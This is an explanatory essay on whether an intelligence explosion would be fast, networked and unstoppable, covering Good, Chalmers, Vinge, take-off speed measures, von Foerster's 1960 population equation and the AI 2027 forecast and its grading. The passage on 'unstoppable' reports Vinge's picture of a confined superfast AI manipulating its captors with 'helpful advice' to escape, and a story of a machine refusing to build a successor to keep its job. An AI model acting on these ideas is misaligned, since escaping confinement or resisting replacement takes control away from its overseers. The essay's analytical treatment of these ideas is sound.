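# Would an intelligence explosion be fast, spread across networked computers and be impossible to stop?

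## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which years of advances happen in months or less because AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps more with the next. The generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helped to build. The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis that people have argued about since the 1960s.

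People often add three further claims to the idea of an intelligence explosion: that it would be very fast, that it would spread across the world's networked computers, and that nobody could stop it. These claims need different evidence, though they are easy to treat as one because many scenarios contain all three. The best-known early version of the argument makes little use of any of them.

### Good's argument

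The statistician Irving John Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

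Most of the argument up to the word "could" follows from the definition. The claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion needs further assumptions that are not part of what "ultraintelligent" means. Someone or something has to choose to build the better machine. Greater intelligence has to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent machines at each step. The steps also must not take longer and longer.

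Good addressed two of these points. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. On the size of the steps, he guessed that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Good (1962) had similarly reasoned that going from a machine with a baby's mind to one with the mind of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Both are guesses about how much harder it is to build a more intelligent machine, and the speed of any explosion depends heavily on that.

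In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the argument's missing steps. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than any human can. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

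The last premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to it. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that keep halving in this way compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow, so there is no explosion even though every machine is better than its maker, as the reasoning requires.

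Chalmers answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among humans, since Alan Turing helped bring about the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is some evidence that returns can be large at the human level, but little evidence that they stay large several generations later. Chalmers also allows that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, might not lead to an explosion in others, such as the ability to solve social problems. The difference between "ever better" and "explosively better" matters to critics too. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to include growth at a rapidly accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators, which is a much stronger claim than an unending series of improvements.

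### Faster machines, better machines and two kinds of growth

A different argument starts from the speed of computers. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double it, and human-level AI systems take over the engineering, running on the computers they design. After two years the speed doubles, so the AI systems finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and takes the series of doubling times from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

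Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. Machines could become more intelligent at a constant pace, with each generation taking two years. They could also become faster without being able to think of anything a slower machine couldn't. The two explosions would reinforce each other if both occurred, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

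Whether a growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how quickly its doubling times shrink. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and about a million billionfold in a century, but it is still finite at every date because only a finite number of doublings has taken place. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so the doublings come closer together. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, the doubling times add up to four years. Infinitely many doublings take place within those four years, and the curve has no value from that point on. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

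Shrinking waits alone don't guarantee that a quantity will reach infinity in a finite time. If the waits were one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their sum would grow without limit, so the quantity would never reach infinity even though its growth kept speeding up. No physical quantity could follow a hyperbolic curve all the way to infinity. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the limit.

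The speed argument also assumes that the engineers' work consists only of thinking. Chips are made in factories, and a factory does not run twice as fast just because its designers think twice as fast. Factory production is therefore a bottleneck, an input that limits how fast the work can go because more of the other inputs cannot replace it.

Many writers on AI now distinguish hardware from methods. Compute is computing power, measured in chips, operations or electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes in compute the hardware and capacity needed both to develop AI systems and to run them. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. A new method that gets the same result from half the compute has the same effect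 as doubling the number of chips, without the need to manufacture more. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy combines compute and the quality of algorithms in a single measure, "effective compute". An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms could start on existing chips, although researchers also need compute to test the algorithms.

### Vinge's essay and the network that wakes up

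Good imagined the ultraintelligent machine as a single object, with artificial nerve cells that signalled to each other by miniature radio over a range much smaller than the machine itself. Networks have a far larger part in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which existing ways of predicting human affairs would fail. He had no particular curve in mind; he wrote of an "exponential runaway", although an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

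Vinge described four routes to this event. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

In the network route, the intelligence comes largely from the millions of people who use the network, rather than from a program that breaks out and spreads, which is what most people now picture. Vinge's evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose collective advice he credited with keeping complicated computer systems running. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. He doesn't explain in the essay what would turn so many connected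 people and machines into one mind, so he suggests this route more than he argues for it.

Vinge also distinguished speed from quality. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like a human mind but faster. "Strong" superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight.

Vinge's essay contains all three claims. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps within days or months. He thought that if networking had spread far enough, it might seem as if all our artifacts had woken at once. He also thought nobody could prevent the change. Each claim has several meanings.

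### What "fast" means

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted take-offs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Kokotajlo reports for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead call a take-off fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years, so a six-month take-off is moderate in Bostrom's terms but fast in theirs.

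In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) measures the speed of a take-off by economic growth instead of by the machines' progress. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise over eight years before it does so over two). His reasoning is that somewhat worse AI comes before better AI and already changes the world a great deal. Even a "slow" take-off is very quick, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year.

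Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for doublings that would fail this test. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast take-off in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent, though the estimates for such early dates are very rough.

Economic output can also lag behind the technology. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but adds little to output until it is close to transforming the economy. Output then jumps without the four-year doubling, so Christiano's test classifies a gradual technical advance as a fast take-off.

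In his Open Philanthropy report, Tom Davidson avoids part of this problem by estimating how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress can be fast without coming in a jump, which the review illustrates with the face of Mount Everest, continuous at every point but steep.

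### What "networked" means

A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks on its own.

A model can be "networked" in three senses:

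- **Reach** means acting on other machines. An agent can send commands across the Internet to computers on another continent while its weights stay in one data centre.
- **Copying** means running the weights on other machines. Once a copy runs elsewhere, switching off the original no longer ends the matter.
- **Distributed training** means using scattered machines to build a better model. The machines have to exchange results as they go, which demands far more of the connections between them than sending a command does.

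Reach and copying spread an existing ability. They could provide resources for an intelligence explosion, but only distributed training would produce better models on the scattered network itself.

### What "unstoppable" means

People who call an intelligence explosion unstoppable may mean that no technical method would stop it, that it would be over before anyone noticed, or that nobody able to stop it would be willing to. Vinge held all three views. He thought confinement impractical and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For each minute that passed for the captors, the prisoner would have almost two years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might only have been adjusting some settings. He also thought competition would defeat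 any ban.

These views call for different remedies. Better engineering might address the worry about confinement, and closer monitoring might address the worry about surprise, but neither helps if the people in charge do not want to stop.

The argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open whether one could be stopped. Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might decide against building successors. He considered motivational defeaters the most likely, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the matter at the US military academy at West Point, the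 consensus was that the government would not try to prevent an explosion, for fear that a foreign power would produce one first.

One of the claims about speed, networks and stopping could also be true while another is false. A company might make five years of progress in five months inside a single data centre with no outside connection, which would be fast but not networked. An agent might act on a hundred thousand computers around the world while its weights sat on one company's servers. Switching off those servers would stop it everywhere, so wide reach need not make an AI system unstoppable. Progress could also be slow by Bostrom's measure and still go unstopped, if a dozen governments each improved their systems a little every year for forty years and none was willing to stop while the others carried on.

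## The population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

World population followed a roughly hyperbolic curve for most of the last two thousand years. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, fitted an equation to that curve. They calculated that if the population kept growing as it had, it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

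The feedback in the population equation resembles the one in an intelligence explosion. More people made each person more productive, and higher productivity led to more people. The equation is useful here because it was based on a long population record, predicted a definite date, and can be checked against more than sixty years of later data.

### The fitted curve

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly's prospects worsen as their number rises, and the population levels off along an S-shaped "logistic" curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate might avoid this slowdown. People form coalitions, and if the coalitions become strong enough, the whole population in effect plays one game against nature instead of many games against each other. A larger coalition could then be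 more effective, so the researchers let productivity (births minus deaths per person per year) rise with the number of people. They called the assumption tentative and left it to be judged against the data.

A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, after they had dropped those that seemed to copy one another. They then looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors and found

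N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. The authors gave margins of error of 0.14 × 10¹¹ on the first constant, 5.5 years on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The date could therefore fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032, and no data of this kind could pick out a particular Friday. As IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes, 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

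### Why the curve reaches infinity

The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that later authors usually drop it, and the equation then follows from a single assumption. Under exponential growth, each person adds the same amount to the population every year. Suppose instead that each person's contribution is itself proportional to N. The yearly increase is then proportional to the square of N:

dN/dt = N² ÷ C

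where C is a constant. Twice as many people produce four times the increase. Dividing both sides by N² shows that the reciprocal of the population, 1/N, falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero at some definite date, t*. Before that date 1/N equals (t* − t) ÷ C, so

N = C ÷ (t* − t)

and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite.

With C rounded to 200 billion and t* to 2027, the equation gives a population of 1 billion in 1827, when 200 years remain, and 2 billion in 1927, when 100 years remain. It gives 4 billion in 1977, 8 billion in 2002 and 16 billion in the middle of 2014. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The real population passed 2 billion around 1927 and 4 billion in the mid-1970s, very close to this schedule, but the United Nations estimates that it did not pass 8 billion until November 2022.

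The curve reaches infinity at a finite date if the increase is proportional to N raised to any power above 1, not just to N squared, though a power only slightly above 1 can put that date very far off. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower power gives slower growth. The same condition separates runaway growth from ordinary growth in models of AI that improves AI.

### The forecast against the count

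The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates, rounded to the nearest tenth of a billion. The last actual figure, for October 2026, comes from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
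| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The equation predicted the world's population well for about three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed it in an essay for *Science*, which had published the original paper. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that it was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

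Accounts differ on when the population fell behind the formula. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) puts the population still ahead in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the change to around 1993. The disagreement is small because the formula gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994 and 5.73 billion for the middle, and the UN's figure for that year lies between the two.

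The equation's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. On the fitted curve, the percentage rate is roughly 100 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, or 1.5% in 1960 and 3% in 1994. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, and then declined. So the population grew faster than the curve required in the 1960s and built up a lead that lasted until the 1990s, which means that anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the equation sound for some thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

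The refitted model no longer matched the data once Willms included the years from 1960 onwards. He proposed more flexible curves that have five adjustable constants and level off at a maximum population.

### What broke

The equation describes a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and more food and goods support more people. Thomas Malthus described the last link in 1798, when extra food mostly meant that more children survived. That link stopped holding during the twentieth century, when the world kept getting richer but richer parents had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists the usual explanations: contraception became easier to get, more women received an education and took jobs, and people moved to cities.

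SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut Von Foerster and colleagues called for. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and nobody ever built one for the whole world.

Even if parents had gone on wanting large families, the curve could not have continued to 2026, because biology limits how fast a population can grow. By 2020 the curve required growth of 14% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to have a baby roughly every twenty months. A year before the final date, the population would have had to double within six months.

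Von Foerster probably did not believe in his date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's view, the larger point was that forecasts from past data fail for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The historian Alan MacEachern, who used von Foerster's papers for his article *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less certain. He says that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never broke character and defended the paper in earnest against its critics.

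The paper jokingly notes that its formula, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also claims that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall's essay casts doubt on how far back such predictions would have worked. In his example, quoted in Nautilus, an observer in 200 BC who extrapolates the trend since the beginning of farming expects today's population by the year 1000. On that evidence, the curve fits well over the period used in the paper, but works much less well as a law that people could have discovered at any time.

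### From people to output and milestones

Von Foerster and his students offered little evidence, beyond the fit, that larger populations cause faster progress. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism. One person's invention can serve everybody, so each person in a larger population benefits from more inventions, while technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, again producing hyperbolic growth. Korotayev (2018) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Kremer traced the pattern back a million years.

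Kremer also compared regions that were cut off from each other when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. The regions that began with more people later had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa the most advanced and Tasmania the least. This test doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, so it is better evidence for the feedback than another close fit would be. But there are only a few such regions, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population.

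Others have modelled the economy instead of population. David Roodman (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. His median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, not as a literal forecast. A model of this kind gives a lot of weight to the long acceleration before 1960, but the growth of world output has not accelerated since.

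William Nordhaus (2021) tested whether the economy was already showing signs of an approaching singularity. He argued that growth can keep accelerating if computers and software can replace ordinary labour and materials easily enough. If they can't, the scarce inputs become bottlenecks. An approaching singularity should produce faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, among other signs. Most of his tests gave evidence against one, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the recent advances in AI, so they are good evidence that earlier computing had not started an explosion but weaker evidence about what AI research systems might do.

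Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, rather than to data on people or money. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one list, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and which Ray Kurzweil used for a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled the other, which starts with the origin of life. Korotayev treated one divided by the gap between successive milestones as the speed of change. A hyperbola accounted for 99.9% of the variation in each list, with the singularity in 2029 for Modis's and 2027 for Panov's.

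The result may depend on how the authors chose their milestones. Modis names three between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, three between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, and three between 1,000 and 100 years ago. Anyone who picks about as many events in each tenfold stretch of time will get a hyperbola that points to roughly the time of writing. That pattern could reflect how change really happened, or how people remember it, with recent events in fine detail and distant ones lumped together. Modis, for example, counts the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs as a single milestone. Even a very close fit to the hyperbola doesn't show which explanation is right.

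Korotayev himself had serious doubts about how the milestones were selected and dated, but he was persuaded because Modis and Panov had worked independently and shared no sources. This rules out copying but not a shared way of thinking. He also shows that the two lists have little in common for most of the time between the first complex animals and the first modern humans. If quite different events give nearly the same curve, the curve may depend more on how the lists were made than on the events. The dates are also less stable than they appear, since Panov's own method had put the singularity in his list at 2004.

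Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity in the 2020s. He thinks the date indicates that the old pattern must end around then, at an inflection point after which change slows down. He puts the start of the slowdown in population growth at about 1973.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with Paul Christiano, turned this history into an argument about AI. He argues that for thousands of years the world economy doubled in less and less time. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking, because the supply of inventors depended on population growth, which had stopped accelerating, and so the economy was no longer heading for a singularity. Machines made up for some of the missing people, since one worker with a tractor could do the work of many. But tractors could not invent better tractors, so money went on producing goods without producing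 many more researchers.

AI could change that. If a company can spend money on computers that do research, greater wealth buys more researchers, who produce more wealth, restoring the feedback loop without more births. The AI systems would only have to be as good at research as people and available in whatever number people could pay for. They would not have to be more intelligent. Their number could also grow faster than human biology allowed in the original loop, since copying a trained model takes far less time than raising a child.

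The argument explains why growth might start to accelerate again, but it does not support the old dates. The constants in the 1960 equation measure how quickly people turned food into more people, not how good AI will be at research or how much it will cost. Progress in AI during the 2020s therefore does not confirm the equation, even though its predicted date falls in the same decade.

A good fit to the past also doesn't show that the underlying process was a single hyperbola. The economist Robin Hanson has described the same economic record as a series of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last. Curves that eventually level off can also look hyperbolic for a long time. The fit does support the more modest claim that feedback between people and technology was strong enough to speed up growth for many centuries. That is a reason to take seriously the possibility of a similar loop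 in AI, but it doesn't settle whether that loop would be strong enough to do the same.

Alexander's argument works only if AI systems do nearly all of the research. If people still had to choose the problems, run the experiments or check the results, the number of people would still limit how fast research went. Companies would also have to be able to keep buying more AI researchers at a reasonable price, which depends on chip factories and power stations as well as on software. A company that doubles its budget gets no more research done if the price of computing doubles too.

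The extra researchers would then have to find enough new ideas, and there is some evidence that they might not. Since 1960 the advanced economies have put a growing share of their people into research, but their growth has not accelerated. One explanation is that the easier discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more work. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the next advance is twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old speed. The argument holds only if AI adds researchers faster than discoveries become harder, and we can't tell from the history of population whether it would.

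Finally, whoever earns the money would have to keep spending it on more AI research. The population loop depended on a similar decision in every household. It ended when parents chose to have fewer children than their grandparents had, even though they could afford more and no food shortage forced the choice.

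## Dated forecasts of superhuman machines, from 1965 to AI 2027

The date in the population equation came from human population growth, but most forecasters who have put dates on superhuman machines reasoned from the growth of computing power. A full forecast of an intelligence explosion includes estimates of when machines will reach human level and how fast they will improve after that, and either estimate can be wrong without the other. Only the arrival dates have been tested so far, because no AI system has yet taken over all of AI research.

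### From Good to Kurzweil

In his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. He gave no figure for how long the intelligence explosion itself would take, so nobody can check that part of his forecast.

In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff set out a series of milestones leading to a machine as capable as the whole computer-science community. Such a machine would speed up computer design, so the same budget would buy more machine researchers each year. His equations reached an "infinity point" after a finite number of years. He counted those years from the machine's creation, so his claim about speed has no calendar date and remains untested.

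Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, always counting from the present, so he also gave a fixed window, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the window has more than three years left.

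The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to calculate when machines would match human intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated how much computing the human retina does, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and arrived at ten trillion operations a second. From the falling price of computing, he expected a supercomputer of that power by 2010 and a personal computer of that power by 2030. Hardware reached that speed earlier than he expected, in supercomputers around 2000 and in a graphics card costing less than $1,000 by 2017, but human-level intelligence did not come with it. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and to be well beyond it by 2050.

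Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote his 1996 essay on shrinking doubling times. He hoped that a small team could write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. Around 2001, the institute he helped found expected such a program to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Those dates have all passed, and Yudkowsky later disowned much of what he wrote in those years.

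In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He calculated that by then, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. He argued that computing gets exponentially cheaper across successive generations of hardware, and that studies of the brain would supply the methods. He repeated both dates in 2024.

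| Forecaster | Arrival | Pace afterwards | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | by 2000, more likely than not | an explosion of unstated length | passed |
| Solomonoff (1985) | not fixed by his formula | infinite within a finite number of years | untested |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005 to 2030 | perhaps days or months | open |
| Moravec (1999) | 2040 | well beyond human level by 2050 | open |
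| Yudkowsky (1996 to 2001) | 2005 to 2020 | infinite speed in about four years | arrival passed, pace untested |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 2029 | Singularity in 2045 | open |

The forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong about when superhuman machines would arrive. Moravec is the clearest example, since he was right about the hardware but wrong to expect intelligence to follow soon after. The young Yudkowsky made a similar mistake about software when he thought a few good programmers could find the missing methods. Neither mistake is evidence about how fast machines would improve once they could do AI research. The forecasters also disagreed widely about that pace. Kurzweil, who put sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, expected a far slower take-off than Vinge did.

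For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. Experts' dates differed by decades, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it.

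Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, which both men accepted, so the result is no reason to ignore experts. The error does not affect their general reason for distrust, which is that people become good forecasters by getting quick feedback on many similar cases, and nobody who predicts the first human-level AI gets such feedback.

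### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes an intelligence explosion almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The group drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI agents that are unreliable in 2025, improve gradually through 2026 and then become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

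In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the explosion, while their medians, the dates with even odds on either side, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities. Many people take the title to mean that the team simply expected the explosion in 2027. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they also chose the date because the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

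A supplement, AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, gives the milestones and the numbers behind them. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research tasks. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human AI researcher, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

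| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | the starting point | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

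The multiplier is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the pace people would manage alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as people alone would make in five. To date each milestone in turn, AI Futures Project estimated how long people would need to reach it by improving only software, then worked out how much AI would shorten that time.

The multipliers shorten decades of work to months. On the median estimate, people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At a constant 25 times the human pace, that work would take about nine months. But the AI systems keep improving as they work, and if the multiplier rises smoothly from 25 to 250, it would take about three and a half months. People would need another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence. With a multiplier that rises from 250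 to 2,000, that step would take about two months.

These are central estimates, and the ranges around them are very wide. The estimate of 95 years of human work has an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Someone who reads only the scenario, which assigns events to particular months, gets little sense of this uncertainty.

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the human-only estimates and gets a median of well over a century, so the forecast of a one-year take-off depends almost entirely on the multipliers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If AI did 95% of research work instantly and the other 5% stayed at the old pace, research would go only 20 times faster. A multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if at most one part in 2,000 of the original work stays at the old pace.

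Another critique, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, works through what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. AI systems could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each one with a twenty-fifth of the compute. Those gains multiply to 2,500. The critique points out that any one of them would be a remarkable achievement, and the multiplier in AI 2027 needs something like all of them together. The forecasters would reply that a superintelligent researcher could manage this. Nobody has evidence from such a system, so this part of the forecast rests on judgement.

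### How AI 2027 has done so far

By late 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that the idea had never had a sound basis. He was certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities, would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term as president. He made the fair objection that one detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly as told. But he declared that the scenario had failed two years before its forecast period ended, based on a change in its author's opinion.

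At the end of December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the forecast date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because it assumed that AI would help research less before it could do all the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo now said "around 2030" and gave 2034 as the model's date for superintelligence. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

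The scenario's predictions for 2025 give a more stable test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that overall progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They preferred this estimate to a simple average over individual predictions, which would have given 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as that agents would be impressive but unreliable, were on pace.

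The accuracy of the individual forecasts varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against a curve that the forecasters had published by mistake, and at 104% when measured against a curve that their model could actually produce.

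If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 take-off would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow, which moved their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July they raised the score to about 75% as more data came in. Without that slowdown, the new score puts the take-off between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90% for the score. According to that month's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

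An average over so many measures can hide the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Second Thoughts objected to the 65% figure on the grounds that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while data centres and benchmark scores pulled up the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already acknowledged this weakness. They now thought that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had first assumed, and that the speed-up had only reached that assumed level by the end of the year. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. High revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but it is only indirect evidence of how much they speed up research.

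### The forecasts of November 2026

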